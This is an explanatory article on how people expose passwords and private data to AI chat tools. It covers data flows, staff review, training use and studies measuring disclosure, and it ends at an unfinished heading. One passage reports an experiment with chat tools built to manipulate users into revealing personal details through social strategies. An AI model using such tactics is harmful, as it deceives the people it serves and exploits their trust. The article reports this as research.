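# How users of AI chat tools expose passwords and private data, and what safer defaults can prevent

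## What happens to the text you type into an AI chat tool?

An AI chat tool lets a person converse with a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Their models normally run on distant servers, so whatever the user types has to leave the user's machine before the model can respond. The text goes to a provider, the company that either runs the model or passes the text on to a company that does. Most providers also keep a copy, at least for a while, so that users can return to old conversations.

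People paste contracts, error logs, letters from a clinic and other people's emails into AI chat tools, because the answer tends to be better when the model has the whole document. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat may reveal far more context about a person than a form or a search query, since users can type anything and the conversation encourages them to add more. Some pasted text contains credentials, meaning anything that grants access to an account or system, such as passwords and API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use a service in the key owner's name and at the owner's expense.

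In an invented example, Ines runs a small online shop and maintains its website herself. One evening the site can't connect to its database, so she copies the configuration file into a chat and asks why.

```
host     = db.example.com
port     = 5433
database = orders
user     = shop_admin
password = maple-tram-62
```

The problem is in the second line. Her database is PostgreSQL, which accepts connections on port 5432 by default. The password is irrelevant to the answer and was sent only because it was in the file.

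### In the browser and on the wire

While the text is still on Ines's screen, anyone beside her can read it, and so can any browser extension with access to the page. Less obviously, so can outside companies whose code the provider has built into the page. Commercial websites routinely carry such code to count visitors, measure advertising or record how people use the site. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) explains that on a chat page this code runs alongside content that the user wrote. The chat tool generates a title for each new conversation from the first prompt and often puts it in the page's title field. The tracking code collects that title, as it would collect a headline on a news site, and sends it to the outside company.

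For Ines the title might be "Database connection failure", which reveals very little. But Bekos and colleagues also found some tools sending trackers the user's prompt word for word. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn passed readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits for a site's operator to replay. A password pasted into tools like these could plausibly be sent the same way. Neither team tested this, as their prompts were short questions about things like pharmacies and pregnancy tests. Tracking also changes quickly. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the later stage of Bekos and colleagues' study.

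When Ines presses Enter, her browser encrypts the message before sending it. The café's wifi operator and her internet company can tell which service she is using, but they can't read what she sent. The provider's network then decrypts the traffic, sometimes on machines that may belong to another company. OpenAI, for instance, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt some requests from other firms' software.

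In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people talking hold readable text, so the company running the app can't read it. In an ordinary AI chat, the company is the recipient and gets your messages in readable form. Dave Richardson of the security firm Lookout made a related point in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026). People who give an AI company access to their encrypted messages lose much of the protection encryption was meant to provide, even though nobody has broken it.

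### The model's input and the stored copy

The provider's software combines each new message with the provider's own instructions and the conversation so far, then feeds all of it to the model, as Jazlan and colleagues describe. If Ines asks a follow-up question, the model therefore receives her password again. If she asks for a corrected version of the file, the reply may well contain the password too, in which case the conversation holds it twice. Answering her does not by itself change the model, but separate software stores the conversation.

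More companies may handle the text than the one named on the screen. The subcontractor list that OpenAI (2026) publishes for its business and API customers includes Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon as cloud computing suppliers. An aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to several companies' models, can add another firm with its own terms. Ines's text therefore passes through systems whose operators she never chose, though this doesn't mean that an engineer at a cloud company is reading about her port number.

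The conversation is then saved in Ines's chat history. Anyone who can open her account can read it there, which might include a relative on a shared laptop or a thief who has her chat password. Storage locations vary. OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT's desktop app keeps conversations on the user's own computer by default, with cloud storage as an option. Providers generally encrypt cloud copies, as Anthropic does for Claude. Encryption protects the chats if someone steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt them, since its systems must do so whenever Ines wants to see them.

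Courts and government agencies may also read users' conversations. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to hand over personal data to comply with the law, and to keep data past the usual deletion date when it receives a valid subpoena. Retention, or how long a provider keeps a conversation after responding, therefore matters even to users who trust the provider's staff.

### People who may open the chat

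People can end up reading ordinary chats, even those unlikely to set off a provider's automated checks for misuse, such as a question about a database port. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open consumers' chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models.

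Anthropic says that by default its employees cannot open a conversation unless the user agreed to share it with feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage rules. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that if the user allows training, a small number of people who work on it may also have access, after the company has detached the user's ID. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, some of them employed by contractors, look at a portion of Gemini chats to judge and improve the answers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them.

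Detaching the account helps protect someone who has asked about a rash, but it does almost nothing for Ines because her file contains the server's address, the user name and the password. A dishonest reader could try to log in without learning who she is.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their rules, and an outsider can't easily check how closely staff follow them. Google and OpenAI both ask users not to enter sensitive material that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and Anthropic's advice specifically mentions passwords and health records.

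If Ines's settings allow it, the provider may also use a copy of her chat to train later models. King and colleagues concluded in 2025 that all six of the large US developers they studied appeared to train on users' chats by default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, clicking thumbs-up on a reply can make the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. If Ines did this in a chat containing her password, the password could be included.

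Providers try to clean this material. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI commits to removing personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", and Anthropic promises tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Such a filter may not recognise `maple-tram-62`. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personal information over real chats. It labelled some strings as international bank account numbers, but none of them were. Most were API keys and similar tokens, which the detector had caught by luck.

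Language models can memorise parts of their training text, so someone using a later model could in principle extract a password from a chat used for training. This seems unlikely for a string that occurs only once in an enormous collection, but the user can't undo the training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, switching training off does not remove earlier chats from models the company has already trained.

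Ines herself controls the last stop, which is sharing the conversation. A share link is a web address that shows a copy of the conversation to anyone who has it. If Ines sends one to a friend, the friend can read the password, and so can anyone the friend forwards the link to. If a search engine lists the page, anyone on the web can find it and read the password too.

### Disclosure, exposure and harm

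*Disclosure*, *exposure* and *harm* are separate events. Disclosure occurs when a user puts sensitive information into a chat. Exposure begins when someone the user did not intend to share it with can read it. Harm is the resulting damage to the user or someone else.

Ines disclosed her password to the provider when she pressed Enter. If only she opens the account, and she deletes the chat a week later without anyone else having accessed it, the password was not exposed. The provider's reviewers are a harder case, because she accepted terms that let them read chats but very likely never imagined one reading hers. It is sensible to count the password as exposed only when her chat appears on a reviewer's screen, because the provider's access controls are supposed to keep staff out until then.

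Exposure does not always lead to harm either. A share link can stay open for months without a stranger finding it. Even if one does, the database may accept connections only from the shop's own web server, which makes the password useless from anywhere else. If the stranger does get in and copies the orders, the harm falls largely on the customers, who did not use the chat themselves.

Other kinds of information can cause harm simply by being seen. King and colleagues use the legal scholar Ryan Calo's distinction between subjective harm, which comes from unwanted observation, and objective harm, which comes from someone using information against a person. People don't feel humiliated when a stranger sees a database password, but when a stranger reads about their diagnosis or affair, the subjective harm may already be complete, even if no employer or blackmailer ever uses the information.

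### What an owner can cancel

Chats contain several kinds of sensitive material. Some of it identifies a person, like a name, a home address or a passport number. Some is sensitive because of its subject, such as health, sex, money or a divorce, and may contain no identifier. Mireshghallah and colleagues give the example of a user asking how much cannabis to put in a drink, in which a detector flagged nothing. People also paste in material that belongs to others, such as a colleague's email, a client's accounts or a patient's record. Some chats also contain credentials, such as passwords.

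A credential is the most urgent of these to deal with. A thief who finds Ines's password can use it within hours, and he can have software try it even if he has no interest in her as a person.

Unlike the others, she can set a new password on the database, which makes the old one useless wherever a copy survives, including the chat history, a reviewer's queue and a training set. She doesn't have to find the copies or persuade anyone to delete them. Changing the password should therefore come before deleting the chat, since deleting the chat alone leaves the old password working.

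Changing a leaked password is a limited remedy. Every program that uses the old password stops working until its owner updates it. That can justify delaying the change, but not skipping it. A new password also can't recover customer records, such as home addresses, that a thief has already copied. Some credentials can't be reset at all. The key to a cryptocurrency wallet stays valid permanently, so the owner can only move the money out before someone else does.

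Users can't change an exposed diagnosis the way they would change a password, and moving house is not a practical response to an exposed address. This kind of information has to be protected earlier, by limiting who receives a copy and how long the copy is kept.

### Consumer, business and API access

Who may read Ines's file, and for how long, depends heavily on the kind of account she used, though the screen may look much the same for each kind.

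With a consumer account, meaning a free or paid personal plan, the readers are the ones described so far, and users have to find and change the relevant settings themselves. Product names don't reliably show which terms apply. Anthropic, for example, applies consumer terms to its programming tool Claude Code when someone signs in with a personal plan, and commercial terms when they use it under a company's contract.

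A business account changes who can read what you type. OpenAI (2026) promises not to train on business customers' data by default. But under its privacy policy, administrators of a business workspace may be able to open what members type, which is access an employer doesn't have to a personal account. OpenAI also lets enterprise customers download logs into their own security systems and keep them for as long as their own policies require. If Ines worked for a larger shop, a business account would be better than a personal one for the company's configuration file, but worse for questions about her own depression.

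The remaining route is the API, the interface through which another company's software sends text to the model. OpenAI does not train on this text unless the customer opts in, but it ordinarily keeps logs for a limited period to detect abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar arrangement. Some customers obtain zero data retention, a promise not to store a request and its answer after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that company staff cannot review the content either. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, some API features store data, and the company reserves the right to make particular models ineligible.

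Someone using an app built on an API may not know that OpenAI or Anthropic is involved. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not cover text sent through its API. OpenAI's agreement is with the company that made the app, and that company may keep its own log of every message, including passwords, under its own terms.

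## How often do people put sensitive information into chats?

People often put sensitive information into chats if a name or a home town counts as sensitive, but rarely if only credentials do. Researchers who examined real conversations found personal details in 8% to more than 70% of them, a range that is wide mostly because they counted different things. Their figures for passwords and keys are all below 1%, although no two studies measured exactly the same thing.

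Researchers outside the providers can't draw a random sample of private chats, so they have to get conversations in other ways. One large study used share links.

### A hundred thousand shared chats

In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) from share links that had appeared in search engines and web archives. They started with 123,961 links, retrieved 102,627 chats and could analyse 100,342. Of these, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft Copilot.

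The team first removed the chat tools' replies, because these can contain made-up email addresses that look real. Software then searched the users' text for strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers and access tokens, and replaced each with a coded label. The label showed the type of data and whether the same value came up twice, without revealing the value.

Next, a language model running on the team's own machine scanned the text for details that fixed patterns miss, such as a diagnosis or an employer. It could assign any of 44 codes, grouped into 12 categories. The codes don't cover religion, race, political opinion or sexual orientation, which the team considered too subjective to judge reliably, so a chat in which someone comes out as gay could be counted as containing no sensitive information.

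The model found 9,623 privacy issues in 8,131 chats, or 8.1% of the total. Location was the largest category with 3,485 issues, followed by profile details such as names and jobs with 2,217. There were 447 financial issues, 327 about health and 250 about authentication, the paper's category for credentials. Another 762 issues spanned more than one category.

Counts are safer than percentages here because the paper's abstract gives percentages with different denominators. The 8% figure for all disclosures is a share of chats, while the 3% figure for authentication data is a share of issues.

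The rate also varied widely by product. About 7% of ChatGPT chats, 10% of Gemini chats, and 37% of Copilot chats contained an issue. Copilot's users may disclose more, or they may share different kinds of chat, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Because ChatGPT supplied 87% of the collection, the overall rate of 8.1% mostly reflects ChatGPT chats.

### What "high risk" means

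Each issue received three scores from 1 to 4. Sensitivity measures how much damage the information could do, and identifiability measures how directly it points to one person. Exposure measures how much the chat reveals, from a hypothetical mention (1) to a real value in a public chat (4).

An issue's risk level depends on the highest of its three scores. A highest score of 2 or lower means low risk, 3 means medium and 4 means high. An issue becomes critical if the chat shows a real value and the information is either of the most sensitive kind, such as a credential, or about health or a child. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 7,327 low-risk issues, 65 medium, 1,984 high and 247 critical.

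Because one score decides the rating, the 2,231 high and critical issues are not a count of people in danger. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with the format of US social security numbers without giving a number. This rates as high risk because such numbers are sensitive and identifying. In another, a man lists his age, weight, medicines and symptoms, which rates as critical even though his identifiability score is the lowest possible.

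A low rating requires an exposure score of 1 or 2, which is for chats that don't reveal an actual value. If the model applied this rule correctly, the three quarters of issues behind the 8.1% that were rated low revealed no actual value. Yet it labelled 3,429 issues as addresses, more than all the issues above low risk combined. Either many of these "addresses" were just the name of a town, or the model scored loosely.

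### How accurate was the detector?

Three privacy experts read 200 of the chats to check the automated detector. It agreed with the majority of the experts in 155 cases, which gives the paper's accuracy figure of 77.5%. The detector flagged 69 of the 100 chats in which the experts saw a problem and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100.

The experts also found the job hard. Two of them initially disagreed on 21 chats and settled their differences before the comparison, but the third still disagreed with them on 30. The three experts found 7, 4 and 24 cases of location information. The model also found 24, about twice the experts' average, so it probably overcounts location, the largest category in the results. It missed many job titles and employers.

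These errors could change the headline figure of 8.1% substantially. The detector had passed 117 of the 200 chats as clean, but the experts found a problem in 31 of those, or 26%. If it missed problems at that rate in all 92,211 chats it passed, the true share of chats with an issue would be about 31%. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't explain how the team balanced the sample, which may contain more difficult chats than usual. Still, 8.1% is better read as the share of chats that one detector flagged than as the share that contain personal information.

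### Credentials in about 1 chat in 400

Suppose that each of the 250 authentication issues came from a different chat. Then

250 ÷ 100,342 ≈ 0.25%

of the chats contained one, or about 1 in 400. If some chats had several, the share is lower. The 762 mixed issues could push it up, since some may include a credential. In the extreme and very unlikely case that all of them do, the share would be about 1%.

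Also, some of the 250 may not have been real secrets. Under the scoring rules, a working password or token in a public chat should always count as critical, but the study found only 247 critical issues of every kind, including those about health, money and children. Either the model often failed to apply the rule, or many of the 250 only mentioned a credential, as in "my API key isn't working".

The model's accuracy on credentials is in effect unknown, because the 200 chats in the expert check contained hardly any. The model flagged one, and the experts flagged four, three and one.

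Even a rate of 1 in 400 matters because regular users accumulate many chats. If the same rate held for private conversations, someone with 400 of them in their history would have, on average, one containing a credential.

### Do people disclose more in long chats?

Of 2,036 long chats, 407 (20%) contained an issue, compared with about 8% of the rest. The paper's claim that long conversations have 2.5 times the rate of short ones comes from this comparison. The paper sets the boundary at 15,000 characters of user text, but its description of how the team split up long chats suggests it was 20,000.

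Longer chats have more room for disclosures. The median chat in the collection has 335 characters of user text, or a few sentences. A long chat has at least 45 times as much text but only 2.5 times the chance of an issue. People in long chats seem to disclose less per character, perhaps because much of the text is code or pasted documents.

Mollaeefar and colleagues also report that risk rises faster and faster with length. They had cut long chats into pieces of roughly 15,000 characters so that the model could handle them. Chats of more than six pieces often had issue rates above 30%, and those of more than twelve often came close to 50% or passed it. However, a constant risk would produce much the same numbers. If every piece has a 6% chance of containing an issue, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one issue in *n* pieces is

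1 − 0.94ⁿ

which comes to 31% for six pieces and 52% for twelve. No growing carelessness is needed to explain the curve. The model also read each piece separately, and the team kept every finding, so longer chats had more chances of a false alarm.

### Do disclosures come late?

The study found 1,182 separate findings in the 407 long chats with an issue, and 709 of them (60%) fell in the last quarter of the conversation. The first three quarters had 149, 143 and 181. The study suggests that users may lose awareness of privacy as a conversation goes on.

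The study may overstate how often people disclose sensitive details late in a chat, because it measured position by dividing the message's number by the total number of messages. If the count starts at one, as in the paper's examples, the only message in a one-message chat sits at 100%, in the last quarter, and no message in a two-message chat can fall in the first quarter. A long chat in this study could easily be a single message containing an enormous pasted document, and every detail in it would then count as a late disclosure. The paper doesn't report how many messages the 407 chats had, so the size of this effect is unknown.

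A few chats may also account for many of the findings. Someone who pastes a client list at the end of a conversation could add dozens at once, but the paper's statistical test treats each finding as independent. Of the 709 late findings, 409 were low risk.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show why people disclose late. The paper discusses theories in which people open up as they come to trust the other party, but it includes the caveat that the nature of the task could explain the pattern equally well. Someone fixing a program may start with a general question and paste the configuration file only when the general answer fails. The 60% figure can therefore support a claim about where the detector found things in long, shared chats, but not the claim that people gradually drop their guard.

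### A lower bound on what?

Mollaeefar and colleagues call their results a lower bound, partly because they looked only at what users typed. When they read chats by hand, they also found uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions, and replies in which the chat tool repeated personal details from earlier conversations. The detector scanned none of this. The argument is fair for these particular chats, although false alarms inflate the count.

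The other argument is that people thought these chats suitable for sharing, so private ones probably contain more sensitive information. That may well be true, but it is an inference, since the team never sampled private chats. Selection could also work the other way if most private chats are quick questions and people share the more substantial ones, such as a chat where they spent an hour improving a CV. The premise is also doubtful, because the team notes that many users apparently didn't understand how public their links were, and someone who meant a link for one friend had less reason to choose a harmless chat.

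Looking at private chats directly is a better test. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model classified 428,865 of the 1,242,109 user messages (34.5%) as containing personal information. The share of conversations with at least one disclosure would be higher, since this figure counts individual messages.

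This study counted disclosures far more generously, so the comparison doesn't show that people disclose at least four times as much in private. Lifestyle and habits make up 19% of the flagged messages, and job and education another 25%. The model also had instructions to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so a question about diabetes for a school essay could count as a health disclosure. The result is consistent with private chats being more revealing, but two studies with such different rules can't establish it.

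In the donated histories, the first half of a person's history contained an average of 52.2% of their flagged messages, so disclosures were spread almost evenly over months of use. This suggests that people don't grow steadily more open with a chat tool the longer they use it, though disclosures may still cluster late within single conversations.

### WildChat and the 70% figure

An earlier and much higher number comes from a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the chats. Users didn't need an account.

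Mireshghallah and colleagues ran their personal-information detector on 5,000 English chats from WildChat, with at most one chat from each IP address. It flagged something in more than 70% of them, even though WildChat's makers had already used another tool to remove personal data. It flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code. Separately, GPT-4 labelled chats by topic, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject such as sexual preferences or drug use.

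The 70% is so high mainly because the detector flags any name of a person or organisation. WildChat contains many stories, and the detector can't distinguish fictional characters from real people, which even human readers sometimes can't do. The detector also mistook keys for bank account numbers, and it made so many errors with passport numbers that the team discarded that category, although one of the strings it flagged was a real passport number.

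WildChat's users are also unusual. People could use it anonymously and without risking a ban from OpenAI, which may have attracted those who wanted erotic stories or were trying to get around the models' rules. Without the limit of one chat per address, story writing became the most common task, because a few heavy users requested many stories.

The problem grew in a later release with 4.8 million conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chat tools changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily traffic that don't look like people conversing. It excludes 677,000 chats from addresses that probably belonged to shared networks and uses only conversations from before September 2024. A disclosure rate calculated from the raw collection would partly reflect automated traffic.

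### Other counts of credentials

The most carefully checked count of secrets also comes from WildChat. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched 82,843 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had written code and found text that looked like a key or other secret in 1,380 of them. Many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in later. After a classifier trained to detect placeholders removed these, 209 remained.

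They then read the 209 by hand. Only 111 contained a real secret, and in 84 of those the user had supplied it. Some users had pasted the same key into several chats, so the 84 contained 34 different keys. The classifier had been right 99.7% of the time on artificial test data, yet almost half of what it let through from real chats was wrong, so any count of credentials that nobody has checked by hand deserves suspicion.

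The 84 chats are about 0.1% of the total. The true share could be higher, because a search for typical key names may miss a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence.

Security specialists seem to paste credentials more often. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) found at least one pasted credential in 1,059 (0.46%) of 230,935 logged sessions from a tool that uses language models to help people test the security of computer systems. Users often pasted a whole settings file containing several keys, much as Ines did with her database configuration. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times, all in three sessions by one user.

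But these sessions are a poor guide to ordinary chats. They average 113 user prompts each, which gives users far more chances to include a credential than a few sentences would. More than half of the affected sessions contained a type of login token that mostly came from captured web traffic. Capturing traffic is a normal part of security testing, so such a token may belong to the system being tested rather than to the person who pasted it.

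Zaman and Garimella also had a category for account credentials. It accounts for 1.87% of their flagged messages, or about 8,000, which is 0.65% of all messages. The label doesn't prove that anyone pasted a password, because the model had to pick the closest of twenty categories, and a message like "I can't log in to my bank" might well end up in this one.

| Study | Material | Credentials found | Share |
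|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 82,843 WildChat conversations with code | 84 conversations, checked by hand | 0.10% of conversations |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 shared chats | 250 issues | about 0.25% of chats |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 230,935 sessions of a security tool | 1,059 sessions | 0.46% of sessions |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1,242,109 messages from donated histories | about 8,000 messages | 0.65% of messages |

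The lowest figure is also the best verified. A reasonable guess for ordinary users is that one to a few chats in every thousand contain a working credential. That guess could be several times too high or too low, and it doesn't cover how many of those credentials anyone else sees.

### What each kind of data can show

Providers have the best data because their logs contain every chat, but outsiders mostly can't check what providers report. Part of *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, for example, uses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that can't be made public, so the paper repeats the analysis on WildChat, a public dataset.

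Other researchers can repeat studies of public chats, but the people in these datasets may not represent chat users in general. Share-link datasets contain chats from people who chose to share them, and WildChat contains chats from people who wanted free, anonymous access. Both sources can show what kinds of sensitive information people disclose and how well a detector works on real text, but neither can show how often chat users in general disclose it.

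Donated chat histories come closest to showing ordinary private use. They cover months of conversation, and researchers can ask the donors about themselves. But someone whose history contains an affair or an employer's secrets can decline to take part. Zaman and Garimella recruited through a crowdwork website and describe their donors as younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries.

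Researchers can survey people who would never hand over a chat, and can ask about their reasons. In one survey that Mollaeefar and colleagues summarise, chat users said they rarely disclose credentials, which fits the counts above. But respondents can only report what they noticed. Ines didn't think of pasting her file as sharing a password, so she might honestly answer in a survey that she has never shared one.

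Some employers run software that inspects text as it leaves a work computer. This can detect sensitive information in private chats without relying on users to remember what they typed or donate their chats. It covers only work devices, and its counts depend on what the employer or the software company has decided to flag. The company publishing the numbers may also sell products that protect against these leaks.

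### Is it right to study leaked chats?

Mollaeefar and colleagues didn't ask anyone's permission to use the chats. The chats were public because users had created links to them, but the outcry that followed suggested to the researchers that many users hadn't understood what this meant, so they treated the material as confidential. They read only the 200 chats in the expert check by hand, sent nothing to outside companies, and promised to delete the collection after publication. They also withheld the details of how they found the links, so that nobody could copy the method to harvest chats.

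These precautions make the results nearly impossible to verify, because nobody else can run a better detector on the same chats to find out whether the true rate is nearer 8% or 31%. The paper also promises not to publish any conversation content, even redacted, but its appendix prints two exchanges that it describes as taken from the dataset, with a company name and an email address masked.

Researchers who find a working password also face the harder question of what they owe its owner. The team did not contact the people in the chats. Doing so would have meant identifying them, which the masking was meant to prevent. But the owners of any credentials that still worked therefore got no warning from the researchers, who were best placed to give one. Mireshghallah and colleagues took a middle course by reporting the sensitive examples they found to WildChat's maintainers.

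Consent reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. WildChat's users accepted terms that covered publication, and the ChatGPT donors agreed to research and were paid, but colleagues whose emails they pasted into chats did not consent. Removing names only partly protects those colleagues and the donors. Zaman and Garimella filtered out messages in which donors described themselves, then had a language model guess each donor's country from the remaining messages. It was correct for 95% of the Indian donors and 53% of the Pakistani donors.

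Users of the security tool are further from giving informed consent. The tool sends logs to its maker unless the user opts out, and the maker supplies the collection to partners and selected customers. Mayoral-Vilches recommends that recipients strip out the keys, and notes that the same scan finds the leaks in the released portions. Users may know that the tool keeps logs, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let the maker's customers receive a working key.

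*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations because collecting real ones could itself harm people's privacy. One language model played a distressed user and another played the chat tool. The researchers knew everything about each invented user, so they could measure how much a third model inferred from the conversation. It recovered between 33% and 41% of each profile. This is a good way to measure what a conversation gives away, but it can't show how often people disclose things, because a model generated what the users revealed.

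## Why do people share more than they mean to?

Most chat users who disclose private things still seem to care about privacy. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Researchers have offered several explanations for why people share it anyway: the task needs the data, removing details is tedious, people misunderstand what happens to a chat, conversation encourages people to confide, and nothing on the screen signals a risk. More than one can apply to the same person, and different ones fit different kinds of information. A sympathetic conversation could explain why someone describes a divorce, but not why Ines pasted a configuration file.

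Much of this discussion relies on *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, for which Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people, nearly all ChatGPT users, in the summer of 2023. Each participant brought at least three of their own conversations and talked the interviewer through them. The team also read 200 chats that users of a browser extension had shared. The worst disclosures are probably missing, because participants chose which chats to bring and could redact them, and one eligible person dropped out rather than discuss sensitive data. The interviews can identify reasons people share more than they mean to, but 19 are too few to measure how common each reason is.

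### The answer is better with the details in

All 19 participants weighed whether the tool could help them before deciding what to disclose. One woman gave ChatGPT her detailed work history because it couldn't improve her CV without it. A man who wanted financial advice wouldn't reveal his family's income, got only general suggestions and gave up. Another participant accepted losing privacy in exchange for a useful tool and called the trade "a fair game".

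*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in a later survey of 211 people in the UK who used chat tools at least monthly. Six respondents said the answers were less relevant once they had removed personal details. Their comments confirm that the problem continued after the early versions of ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

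People also share details that the task doesn't need. In one of the 200 shared chats, a user asked for help with code containing two phone numbers unrelated to the fault. Ines's password wasn't needed either, so the need for a good answer can't explain why she shared it.

### Removing details takes work

Fifteen of the 19 interviewees had tried to protect themselves by hand. Some gave false details, such as the name of a different college. Two took personal information out of emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, then put it back. One man proofread an unpublished paper a sentence or two at a time so that ChatGPT would never have the whole text. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is tedious and people forget to do it. One participant had forgotten that he wasn't allowed to share his work data at all.

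People seem to share in whichever way takes less work, which can also protect their privacy. One woman pasted only parts of her CV because selecting all of it was a nuisance. Another uploaded whole PDFs of research data to Claude because uploading was easy, and for Ines the easier option was to copy the entire file.

Removing sensitive information from prompts looked less common in the later survey than in the interviews, with 27% of respondents saying they had done it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the interviewers counted a wider range of tactics, including asking only for general advice, and had an hour or more to help people remember.

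### What people believe happens to a chat

The 2023 interviewees also drew diagrams of how they thought ChatGPT worked. Four drew a message going in and an answer coming out, with little sense of what happened in between. Eight thought it searched the internet or a database for keywords and combined the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model generates the answer word by word.

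They were also divided about how the company improves the model. Ten thought the company trained it on their messages, although two of those ten thought this produced a personal model that only they would use. Eight thought the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer had been good. Someone who believes this has trouble seeing how a postcode typed today could later turn up in a stranger's answer.

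Malki and colleagues used mock-ups of a settings page to test what people believe about opting out of training and deleting chats. In the study, 54% correctly answered that opting out stops future use but leaves what the model has already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. About 43% expected that deleting their chats would remove those learned patterns within days. People who believe this may well share something because they assume they can take it back later.

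Not every misunderstanding of how chat tools work leads people to share more. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants confused a chat tool's memory, which stores notes about one user, with training the model that everyone uses, and this confusion tended to make them more worried.

It is harder to show that false beliefs lead people to disclose private data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of 846 Chinese adults, many of whom disclosed personal information to a chat tool despite high concern. They did so for convenience and because they believed, sometimes mistakenly, that the tool would keep the information confidential. Because convenience was also a motive, it is hard to tell how many would have stopped if they had not held a mistaken belief.

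### A conversation invites confidences

One of the 2023 interviewees told the Bing chatbot that he missed his dead brother. When it asked about his brother, he shared many memories. "He wanted to know everything," he said of the chatbot. Six of the 19 interviewees described treating a chat tool as a friend or therapist. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chat tools for their mental health, often said they told a chatbot things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and didn't judge them.

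Need may influence how much people share as much as a chatbot's friendly manner does. Several people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) felt they had nowhere else to turn for mental health support, which made them more willing to skip privacy checks. Someone in that position might also share the same details in a plain web form, which has no friendly manner.

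The way a chat tool talks can cause people to reveal more about themselves. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to different chat tools, some designed to extract personal details. Those tools obtained significantly more personal information than the benign ones. The most effective strategies used the social nature of disclosure, and people exposed to them perceived little risk. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary products have this effect to the same degree, since it came from tools built to pry.

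Only two respondents in Malki and colleagues' study mentioned being caught off guard by a human-like conversation. This could mean that it rarely happens or that people rarely notice it.

### Nothing on the screen looks risky

A chat box looks much the same whether the user is typing a recipe or a diagnosis. One of the 2023 interviewees used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sent her code to a remote server. She thought it was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline". Copilot ran inside a program that felt like part of her own computer.

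ChatGPT's opt-out settings were little help. In August 2023, ChatGPT trained on chats by default. Most participants could find the switch to opt out, but it also turned off their chat history. A separate form let them opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article and none of the 19 participants found it. OpenAI has since replaced these settings, so they explain early users' behaviour better than current users'. Even so, only 29% of the later UK respondents knew they could opt out, and 7% had done so.

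*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study that put a privacy panel inside the chat, offers some evidence that people overshare partly because nothing shows them how much they are sharing. One participant said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". The participant had never thought about the risk, let alone weighed and accepted it.

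Others have considered the risk and given up on keeping their data private. Nine of the 19 interviewees justified sharing by saying that their data was already on social media or in government databases. A UK respondent felt that even avoiding chat tools was no protection, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". A warning would probably have little effect on this person.

### What a representative survey found

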